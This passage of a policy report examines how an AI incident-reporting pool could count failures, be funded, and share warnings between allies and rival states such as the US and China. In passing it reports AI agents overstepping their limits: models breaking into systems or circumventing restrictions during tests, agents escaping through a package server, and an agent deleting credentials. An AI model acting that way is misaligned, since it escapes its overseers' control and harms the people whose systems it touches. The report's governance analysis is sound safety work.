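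The first rate is nearly 5,000 times the second, but the model may not have been that much more dangerous in the UK tests. The UK testers deliberately connected every run to the internet, whereas Anthropic searched runs in which the model might have had access. Anthropic also counted only break-ins, while the UK figure includes other unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. A fair comparison would use the same definition and count only runs in which the model could have failed.

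Widening a search can make the same events look rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins among 481 million records, a rate of one in 120 million. Dividing by only the 9.2 million records with signs of internet access gives a rate of one in 2.3 million.

Comparable reports also need a common unit for measuring how often violations occur. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of a safety report on an Anthropic model, the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one run. If the rate were 0.01% per completion and violations were independent, about 2% of runs with 200 completions would contain at least one violation.

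Counting runs can mislead too, because some last much longer than others. Suppose two agents each overstep once per 1,000 hours of work. If the first agent's runs last six minutes and the second's last ten hours, the first will overstep in about 10 of every 100,000 runs and the second in about 1,000. A pool should therefore collect the number of agent-hours as well as the number of runs.

### Why developers may withhold the denominator

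The number of runs in everyday use reveals how much business a developer has. The number of test runs gives rivals an idea of its computing capacity, and a sudden increase may reveal that a new model is nearly ready. A low number of test runs could embarrass the developer or help a plaintiff argue that it tested too little. A developer may also prefer to publish its count of failures without the number of runs, which customers would need to compare failure rates.

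These are good reasons to keep the number from rivals, but not from a custodian with a duty of secrecy. A developer that distrusts the custodian could give a range instead. In the earlier invented query, developer D had 290 flagged runs. If D disclosed only that it had searched between 500,000 and 2 million runs, its rate would lie between 14.5 and 58 per 100,000. Even the lower figure is almost five times most other developers' rates, so the custodian would know to investigate. But a range that wide could hide a doubling of the rate from one month to the next, so tolerance-based monitoring would need the exact number or an auditor who had seen it.

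## Who pays for the pool?

A custodian has to pay people to read reports, check denominators and call reporters back. The sums are modest, but aviation groups have still had to defend the budget of NASA's reporting system. In April 2025 the CVE Program, which assigns ID numbers to software flaws, came within about a day of losing its contract.

### A regulator's budget

The FAA pays for ASRS, NASA's aviation reporting system. In September 2025, NASA put the cost of processing the reports at about $3 million a year, $2.84 million of it for labour. It expected 126,000 reports, or about $24 each. The cost per report is so low partly because airlines forward 85% of the reports electronically and most reports never get a full analysis.

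NASA gives the same cost for its railway system, which is expected to receive only 4,000 reports, or about $750 per report. Both systems need trained staff however many reports arrive, so a new AI pool would also look expensive if judged by cost per report.

NASA's contract doesn't cover the time people spend reporting. NASA allows half an hour per report and values that time at about $3.3 million a year across the two systems. An engineer may need days to reconstruct what an AI agent did, so reporting could cost developers far more than the custodian spends.

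NASA decides what happens to each ASRS report, but the FAA's funding limits how many reports NASA can afford to analyse. The FAA once warned that it might withhold this funding because of "budgetary shortfalls", and two trade groups objected, according to AIN (2007). A frozen budget can do similar damage more slowly. Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports soared. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a flat budget buys about 22% less after ten years.

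Pilots pay nothing to report, so cost keeps nobody out, but there are also no fees to help cover a funding shortfall. When NASA invited comments on its reporting systems in 2025, it received 640, overwhelmingly in support, but funding remained the FAA's decision.

### Selling a dictionary

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre earns its own money, mainly from WHODrug Global, a dictionary of medicines. WHO's *Uppsala Reports* describes this income as a guarantee of the centre's scientific independence. The centre has around 200 staff. Funnelfeedr's *WHO COLLABORATING CENTRE FOR INT DRUG MONITORING*, a business directory entry, puts its revenue between 500 million and 1 billion Swedish kronor (very roughly $50 million to $100 million). Because the revenue also pays for producing the dictionary, dividing it by the number of side-effect reports would greatly overstate the cost per report.

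No single government or customer can easily shut the centre down by refusing to pay. Drug companies are natural buyers of a drug dictionary, and the centre looks for side effects of their products, but one buyer among many has little leverage. A subtler risk is that the centre assigns its best people to the work that brings in money. Its charges for detailed case data may also keep out researchers with small budgets.

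MedDRA, the medical dictionary used to code side effects, is priced more fairly. Companies pay according to their revenue, while regulators, academics, healthcare providers and non-profit organisations use it free, according to LIMSWiki. Drug companies need the codes to file their reports, so they can hardly cancel their subscriptions.

An AI custodian could eventually sell a coding scheme, or tests built from past failures, but it would need other support at first, as the Uppsala centre did in 1978, when Sweden provided its facilities. Developers would have little reason to buy an AI coding scheme until regulators or customers expected them to use it. A custodian that depended on income from tests would also be tempted to charge for the lessons it was supposed to spread.

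### How CVE nearly stopped

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal funding to run the CVE Program was about to expire. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the program's website would stay up but would list no new flaws after 16 April. Companies could still have used the existing CVE numbers, but would have had no shared way to refer to flaws found later. Within hours, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months.

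CISA and MITRE described the problem differently. CISA's Hartman, in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, blamed "a contract administration issue" and denied any lack of funding. MITRE's Yosry Barsoum said CISA had "identified incremental funding", according to The Record. The difference hardly matters to users, because late paperwork or a budget cut would have stopped the numbering.

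News outlets reported different values for the contract: $29 million in SecurityWeek, about $40 million in KrebsOnSecurity and $57.8 million in The Record. The entry in HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, helps to explain the difference. The order allowed spending of up to $57.8 million over two years, so $29 million is about one year's share. The order also covered other engineering work.

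A separate one-year order from September 2025, for CVE support alone, was worth up to $8.2 million and paid for about 43 full-time staff, according to HigherGov. With about 65,600 new records forecast for 2026, that would come to about $125 per record. The true cost per record may be higher, because the two orders overlapped until March 2026. Both figures leave out the work of the more than 530 numbering organisations.

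The extension was due to end in March 2026, but CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract before then. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CVE used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget but now appears to have a protected budget line. MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, which a person close to the programme called "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Outsiders therefore can't judge how long the money will last.

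A protected budget line also depends on the budget around it. The Trump administration proposed cutting about $700 million from CISA's programmes in fiscal 2027, or about $360 million after transfers and other adjustments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026). The proposed cuts include election security and workforce development.

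Two members of Congress tried to give CVE a firmer legal basis through an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would have let the programme keep unspent money from year to year and accept voluntary foreign funds. The House Rules Committee didn't select it for a vote, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Even if it had passed, Congress could still have appropriated too little for the programme.

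The amendment would also have let CISA's director appoint most of a new 15-member board. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work at CISA, writes in an analysis for runZero (2026) that CISA holds only three of the 24 current seats but already has outsized influence because it pays for everything. Beardsley would welcome a board that could give MITRE orders. The fear is that overt US control would drive other countries to set up their own numbering systems.

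### Backups or rivals?

Several groups acted without waiting for Congress. The Stack reported that during the crisis a CVE board member announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over MITRE's work, and Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched GCVE, a decentralised system for identifying flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. A commentator on Energy Central says the CVE Foundation had lined up more than enough money, but that CISA campaigned to remain the funder. The foundation has been reconsidering its plans since the new contract.

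The EU agency ENISA runs the European Vulnerability Database. An ENISA official told Nextgov/FCW that the database relies on CVE numbers and doesn't compete with the CVE programme. It gives people a second place to look up a flaw, but it would not by itself replace the CVE system if numbering stopped.

So far these efforts seem to have added some resilience without splitting the record, mainly because the EU database and VulnCheck kept the same numbers. GCVE offers more independence, but if two systems number the same flaw separately, somebody has to match the entries. The larger threat is a change in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which CSO Online reports is in early discussions, to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE's. Companies might then have to track every flaw under two numbers.

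From the start, an AI pool could give a second organisation a protected copy of its records and the right to take over issuing case numbers if the first organisation stopped.

### What the payer gets

Many cybersecurity sharing centres rely on membership fees, which spread the cost but can shut out organisations that most need help. The US centre for state and local governments began charging for membership in autumn 2025, after its federal funding ended. This change is hardest on small towns with no security staff.

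| Model | Who can stop the money | Who gains influence by paying | Whom the price may keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | The FAA | The FAA, through the size of the budget | Nobody |
| Uppsala centre | Customers, if many leave together | Dictionary buyers, to a small degree | Researchers who need detailed case data |
| MedDRA | Regulators, if they stop using the codes | Large companies, which pay most | Few, since small companies pay less |
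| CVE | CISA or Congress | CISA | Nobody |
| Members' sharing centre | Members that leave | The largest members | Small organisations |

The Frontier Model Forum, which depends on support from its member companies, is closest to the last row. Its mandate, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*, covers sharing among industry, civil society and government, but so far only members take part. Member funding lets companies start without a new law. But with so few payers, a company that disliked a warning about its model could threaten to leave and take a large part of the budget with it.

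A government AI institute could run the pool free of charge for developers and researchers. The pool would then have CVE's weakness, since one government could cut the budget in any year, and foreign members would have little say.

### A rough budget

The following illustrative budget is for a custodian with 20 staff. The CVE order cost about $190,000 per full-time worker. Engineers who can investigate AI failures would probably cost more, because developers compete to hire them.

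| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 analysts, lawyers and managers | $190,000 each, as for CVE | $1.9m |
| 10 engineers and statisticians | $400,000 each | $4.0m |
| Repeat trials | 200 faults, 3,000 runs each, $1 per run | $0.6m |
| Secure systems, audits and other costs | Five times NASA's $160,000 | $0.8m |
| Contingency | About 10% | $0.7m |
| Total | | $8.0m |

If six of the analysts worked only on reports, they could spend about five hours on each of 2,000 reports a year, and the pool would cost $4,000 per report. If automatic monitors filed 100,000 reports instead, the cost would fall to $80 per report, but the analysts would have only about six minutes for each. A funder who judged the pool by its cost per report would favor the second arrangement, even though it is worse.

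### A levy on developers

US drug regulation offers a precedent for making an industry pay. Each year the FDA calculates how much it needs from drug companies and sets its fees to raise that sum, with 20% coming from applications and 80% from annual programme fees, according to the Federal Register. That sum can include money for a reserve. Fees on medical devices alone have a base target of about $418 million for fiscal 2027, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The AI custodian's $8 million would be about 2% of that.

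The next table divides the $8 million among six invented developers in three ways.

| Developer | AI revenue | Equal fees | In proportion to revenue | In proportion, with no share above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50bn | $1.33m | $4.00m | $2.00m |
| B | $30bn | $1.33m | $2.40m | $2.00m |
| C | $10bn | $1.33m | $0.80m | $2.00m |
| D | $6bn | $1.33m | $0.48m | $1.20m |
| E | $3bn | $1.33m | $0.24m | $0.60m |
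| F | $1bn | $1.33m | $0.08m | $0.20m |

Equal fees are hardest on F, which would pay 50 times as large a share of its revenue as A would. Proportional fees fix that but make the pool depend on A for half its income. The cap halves that dependence but charges C as much as A. It is worth having while membership is voluntary, because A could leave. The case for a cap is weaker if the law requires payment.

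A levy could instead depend on the computing power a developer uses for training. This would reach a company that had built a powerful model but sold little. But a developer with more efficient methods would pay less for an equally capable model, and the collector would learn figures that rivals would want. Revenue seems the better basis because companies already keep audited accounts, although a company like Google would have to separate its AI income from its other income. Makers of free open-weight models might pay almost nothing under a revenue levy, so it would need a minimum fee for the largest of them.

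Companies can still have some influence when payment is compulsory. The FDA negotiates with the drug industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, so the companies that pay also help decide what the money is for. An AI levy should go straight to the custodian at a rate fixed for several years, and the payers should not be able to attach conditions.

An endowment would give the most independence, but the custodian would need $200 million to cover the whole budget by spending 4% of the fund each year. A mixed arrangement is more realistic. At that rate, $25 million from developers, governments and foundations would provide $1 million a year, enough to keep a small team receiving urgent reports and protecting the records while a levy paid for the rest. A reserve of $4 million would keep the full staff at work for six months, which is ample for a late contract like CVE's.

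A levy would need legislation, so developers would probably have to fund the pool themselves for the first few years. They could commit to five years at a time, with the 25% cap, and let small developers and independent researchers submit reports and read the lessons for free. A member that left early would still owe the rest of its fees, which would make it harder to suppress a warning by withholding money.

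## Can rival states share?

A country, like a company, can damage a pool by withholding its fees. On 22 January 2026, the United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), which sponsors the drug-monitoring programme behind VigiBase. According to the US health department's statement *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the country will now deal with WHO only to finish leaving and will work directly with other countries instead. It left $278 million in dues unpaid, and WHO considers the withdrawal incomplete until it pays, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The US also gave up its place in the network that shares flu samples for each year's vaccines.

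It is unclear whether US reports of drug side effects still reach VigiBase. The HHS statement does not mention them, and the data that Panajotovikj and Mestres compared end three weeks before the US left WHO. The drug-monitoring programme has its own list of members, so leaving WHO may not automatically end US participation.

VigiBase has about 12.4 million reports in common with the two main US databases, nearly a third of its total after removing duplicates. If a third of all reports disappeared evenly, strong patterns would still be detectable. In the earlier example of ten pooled countries, the lower limit of the Uppsala centre's measure would fall only from 1.42 to about 1.3. The loss would be much worse for a new medicine sold only in the US, because VigiBase might have no reports about it.

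The US Food and Drug Administration now publishes its reports in real time, so analysts in Uppsala could still copy some of what they needed. Direct agreements are a poor substitute for a pool, because a country would have to negotiate 179 of them to replace a pool of 180 members.

### A law that conflicts with embargoes

A country can also make sharing harder without leaving. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. The rules forbid people to send details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese phone maker learned of a flaw at the start of CERT/CC's usual 45-day embargo, the ministry could know 43 days before the public did.

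The ministry has enforced its claim to early notice. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and told the software's developers. The next month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that flaw reports also reach organisations linked to China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency.

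Microsoft had to decide how to treat partners subject to this law. Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, so they can prepare protection for their customers. In July 2025, hackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at hundreds of organisations, starting a day before Microsoft released its first patches. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, and Bloomberg reported that the company was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details.

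Nobody has publicly proved that a partner leaked the SharePoint flaws. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a contest in May, and the hackers may have found the flaws on their own. Microsoft nevertheless stopped giving sample attack code in August to partners in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Those partners now get a general written description when the patch comes out.

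This rule is sensible because it depends on whether a partner can legally keep a secret. But an AI pool that applied it consistently would sometimes have to exclude Western companies too, since the EU and the White House also expect prompt reports of some flaws and incidents. A Chinese developer could reasonably distrust a pool whose American members must inform their own government.

### An exchange that survived

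Nuclear plant operators in rival states have shared reports for decades. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet authorities told the public nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

An operator that has an accident or a close call sends a report to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO's staff look for lessons and pass them to other operators. Teams of engineers from other countries also visit plants to review how they run, and WANO keeps the results confidential. Its Moscow centre stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

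The arrangement has probably lasted because an accident in one country turns people against nuclear power in others. The operators also rarely compete for the same customers, and a report about a stuck valve reveals little about weapons. Because the members are companies, governments did not have to negotiate a treaty. AI developers might also fear a public backlash, but American and Chinese developers do compete for customers, and what they know about their models may have military value.

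Governments in open confrontation have kept up narrower exchanges. In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, and stopped sending the detailed data on its forces that the treaty required. But it promised to keep warning the US before test launches of ballistic missiles, under a 1988 agreement. Both countries need those warnings so that neither mistakes a test for an attack.

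More ambitious arrangements have been less durable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over each other's territory. The treaty is a good model of limited inspection, but the US left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### What governments have set up for AI

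The main group of government AI institutes began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members include the US, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Members compare ways of testing models. In one pilot exercise, they used software from the British and Singaporean institutes, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The network does not keep a shared record of incidents.

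In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 over US objections. The panel summarises published research on non-military AI, so it could help countries agree on what the evidence shows, but it has no role in receiving confidential reports.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *Bessent*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out controls on chip exports.

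Days later, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments said in nearly identical statements that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). However, the summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026).

A week after that announcement, the US was still planning to propose an emergency notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes,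 2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention the military agreement, and neither account mentions the incident channel.

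| Channel | What governments announced | What operates in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Joint work on testing | Joint tests, but no pool of incidents |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly reports on the evidence | A panel with 40 members |
| UN dialogue | Yearly meetings, starting in Geneva in July 2026 | A forum for discussion, with no confidential reporting |
| US-China AI dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits, with a further round in November | At least one round, in September |
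| US-China incident channel | Prompt notice of serious incidents | No public sign that it has opened |

The United States and China held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the September talks their first. Officials also planned further rounds at the time of the Geneva talks, so an announcement of future talks is weak evidence that a lasting channel will follow.

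An existing channel may still fail when relations are at their worst. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular test messages about small matters would help, because officials would learn whom to contact and notice if nobody replied. The proposed channel covers only serious incidents, so the two governments may rarely get to practise using it. It also would not cover smaller incidents, such as a coding agent deleting one customer's credentials.

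### The cryptography warning

A recent discovery shows how governments and companies can divide up dangerous information. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they told the US government first. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

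The US government therefore learned of the weaknesses first, and a close ally learned enough to confirm them. Everyone else, including China, learned that some current cryptography is weaker than experts had thought and that the newer US standards are not affected. A bank in Shanghai can respond by replacing its old cryptography sooner, without learning how to attack anyone else's.

But China has to take the warning largely on trust. It is developing its own replacement standards, and its officials may suspect advice that favours American ones. Because the companies went to their own government first, Chinese officials may also worry that US agencies will use the weaknesses before everyone has replaced the old cryptography. Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a Chinese developer might find them too, and it now knows there is something to look for.

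### What can cross a rivalry

Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways cooperation on AI safety could backfire. It might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than another, expose national secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They concluded that rivals could cooperate more safely on common protocols and ways to verify claims than on shared infrastructure and tests of AI models.

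They did not compare the benefits, so the ranking of them below is a judgement. The examples are hypothetical information that a US developer could send to China about agents escaping through a package server, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A rank of 1 means the greatest shared benefit or the least information revealed.

| Information | Example | Benefit | Exposure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
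| Urgent hazard warning | "Agents are escaping through this type of server. Check yours now." | 1 | 2 | That an incident happened, and roughly what the model can do |
| Defensive lesson | Server settings that stop the escape | 2 | 1 | Little, once the sender has fixed its own servers |
| Test method | A sealed practice network with the same weakness | 3 | 4 | How to measure, and perhaps improve, a model's hacking ability |
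| Full transcripts | Every command and message from the agents | 4 | 5 | Attack methods, private data and material for training a rival model |
| Coded counts | 12 escapes in 100,000 test runs | 5 | 3 | How much the developer tests and how often its controls fail |

Rivals should share warnings and defensive lessons first, because the recipient can use them without knowing much about the sender. In the early 1960s, for example, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, according to Bucknall and colleagues. These early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details about the weapons.

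Some safeguards, such as better ways of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make the model more useful. A government that believed its developers were ahead might not want to share them with a rival. It would be easier to start by sharing server settings.

Coded counts offer the least benefit because a rival can't easily check them or tell whether a low count reflects good controls or poor reporting. Common definitions would help, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident. They could do this before sharing any incidents, and each country could use the definition in its own records.

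Test methods are useful to engineers, but some reveal much more than others. A test for whether an agent deletes unrelated files would probably be safe to share. A test of hacking or weapons knowledge may come with techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a simple instruction that greatly improved performance on many tasks. Rivals could share software that runs and records tests without sharing such techniques.

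Full transcripts could explain a failure best, but a rival rarely needs them to prevent a similar one. Sharing them would make sense between allies, or in a joint investigation after an incident had harmed people in both countries. Even then, the developer would probably have to remove private data and working attack code.

### Export controls

Export rules may stop an engineer from sending information that both governments would like to share. US law can treat sending technical information abroad as an export even if nobody ships a product. It generally exempts publicly available information, so a developer could publish a safety lesson without a licence but might need one to send the same lesson confidentially to a Chinese company. A pool that kept its reports secret to encourage candour could therefore create a legal problem for its members.

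In October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. The responsible ministries say they want to prevent AI from escaping control or spreading improperly while allowing normal international exchanges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

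Governments could solve part of the problem with a general licence for warnings, incident codes and defensive settings. Without one, a company's lawyers might spend days deciding whether its engineers could send an urgent warning. The licence should exclude model weights and training methods, which other developers rarely need in order to respond to an incident.

The dispute over chips could still disrupt the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Disagreements over chips and export controls remained after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Keeping these subjects out of the incident channel was a good decision, but either government could stop answering messages in response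 to a new restriction.

### False and missing reports

A government might send a false warning to slow a rival's work, but the recipient can benefit from checking a warning even if it doubts it. Suppose China warns that agents are escaping through a common type of server. Checking its logs would cost a US developer $100,000, and catching a real escape early would save $20 million, so the check is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 0.5% chance of being true. Suspending all tests for a month might cost $10 million, which would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 50%.

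A warning should include something the recipient can easily check, such as a server setting or a pattern in its logs. If it only asks developers to stop work, they will have good reason to suspect the sender's motives.

Withheld reports are harder to deal with because a country that reports nothing may have had nothing to report. They can also destroy trust in the custodian. HHS justified the US withdrawal from WHO partly by saying that WHO had praised China's response to COVID-19 despite evidence that China had underreported cases and suppressed information. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a custodian that passes on a government's figures without saying which ones it has checked will be open to the same criticism.

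According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argue that talks on AI safety would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the US to take part, but it also gives China a reason to say less. The exchange would have to give both countries something they could not easily learn by spying.

Outside evidence can discourage governments from hiding incidents. Sweden's radiation detectors exposed the Chernobyl accident, and cloud companies or the victims of a break-in might expose AI incidents. Suppose a government hides ten incidents and outsiders have an independent 10% chance of discovering each one. The chance that they discover at least one is 65%. But outsiders would have almost no chance of discovering a near miss inside a closed test network.

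For those cases, inspectors would need a way to confirm what a developer reports without seeing its model or other secrets. Bucknall and colleagues discuss audits whose results another party can verify, but many of the methods are immature. A country that helped to build the checking software could also hide a flaw in it that would let its own developers cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws.

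### Allies first, or everyone?

Allied countries could start sharing sooner than rivals. Their AI institutes already run tests together, and many of the leading developers are in the US. Allies could agree on how to protect reports before exchanging any, and could share test methods and some transcripts they would never send to a rival. A smaller group would also find it easier to investigate a leak.

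The argument for including all countries is that AI models and their failures cross borders. People around the world run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, and an American AI agent can break into a server in any country. If only allies write the codes and rules, China may create its own system, and engineers would have to translate between the two. Countries that join later may also see the pool as a tool of US policy.

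The earlier example of six developers that share a fault gives a rough idea of what rivals could add. Suppose four Chinese developers with the same fault join and each makes another 5,000 runs.

| Who reports | Chance of at least three sightings |
|---|---|
| The original six | 58% |
| Six, plus four Chinese developers that report one sighting in five | 66% |
| All ten, reporting every sighting | 88% |

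Universal membership would help a lot if everyone reported fully. But if the new members held back most of what they saw, the gain would be small, and the original six might also start withholding reports for fear of a leak. The larger pool could then easily receive fewer reports than the smaller one.

It is therefore better to begin sharing confidential reports in a pool among allies. The pool should publish its warnings, defensive lessons and coding scheme so that Chinese developers can use them from the start, and it should accept warnings from those developers even if they are not members. Allied governments could also collect reports from their own users about failures of Chinese open-weight models without waiting for China to join.

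Admission should depend on a member's conduct, such as whether it can keep an embargo and let reviewers check its reports. Relations between countries change, so a list of friendly countries, though simpler, could become outdated. The US was one of WHO's largest funders before it left. It had to give a year's notice, which gave other countries time to prepare. An AI pool could require the same notice and let the remaining members keep the reports they had already received.
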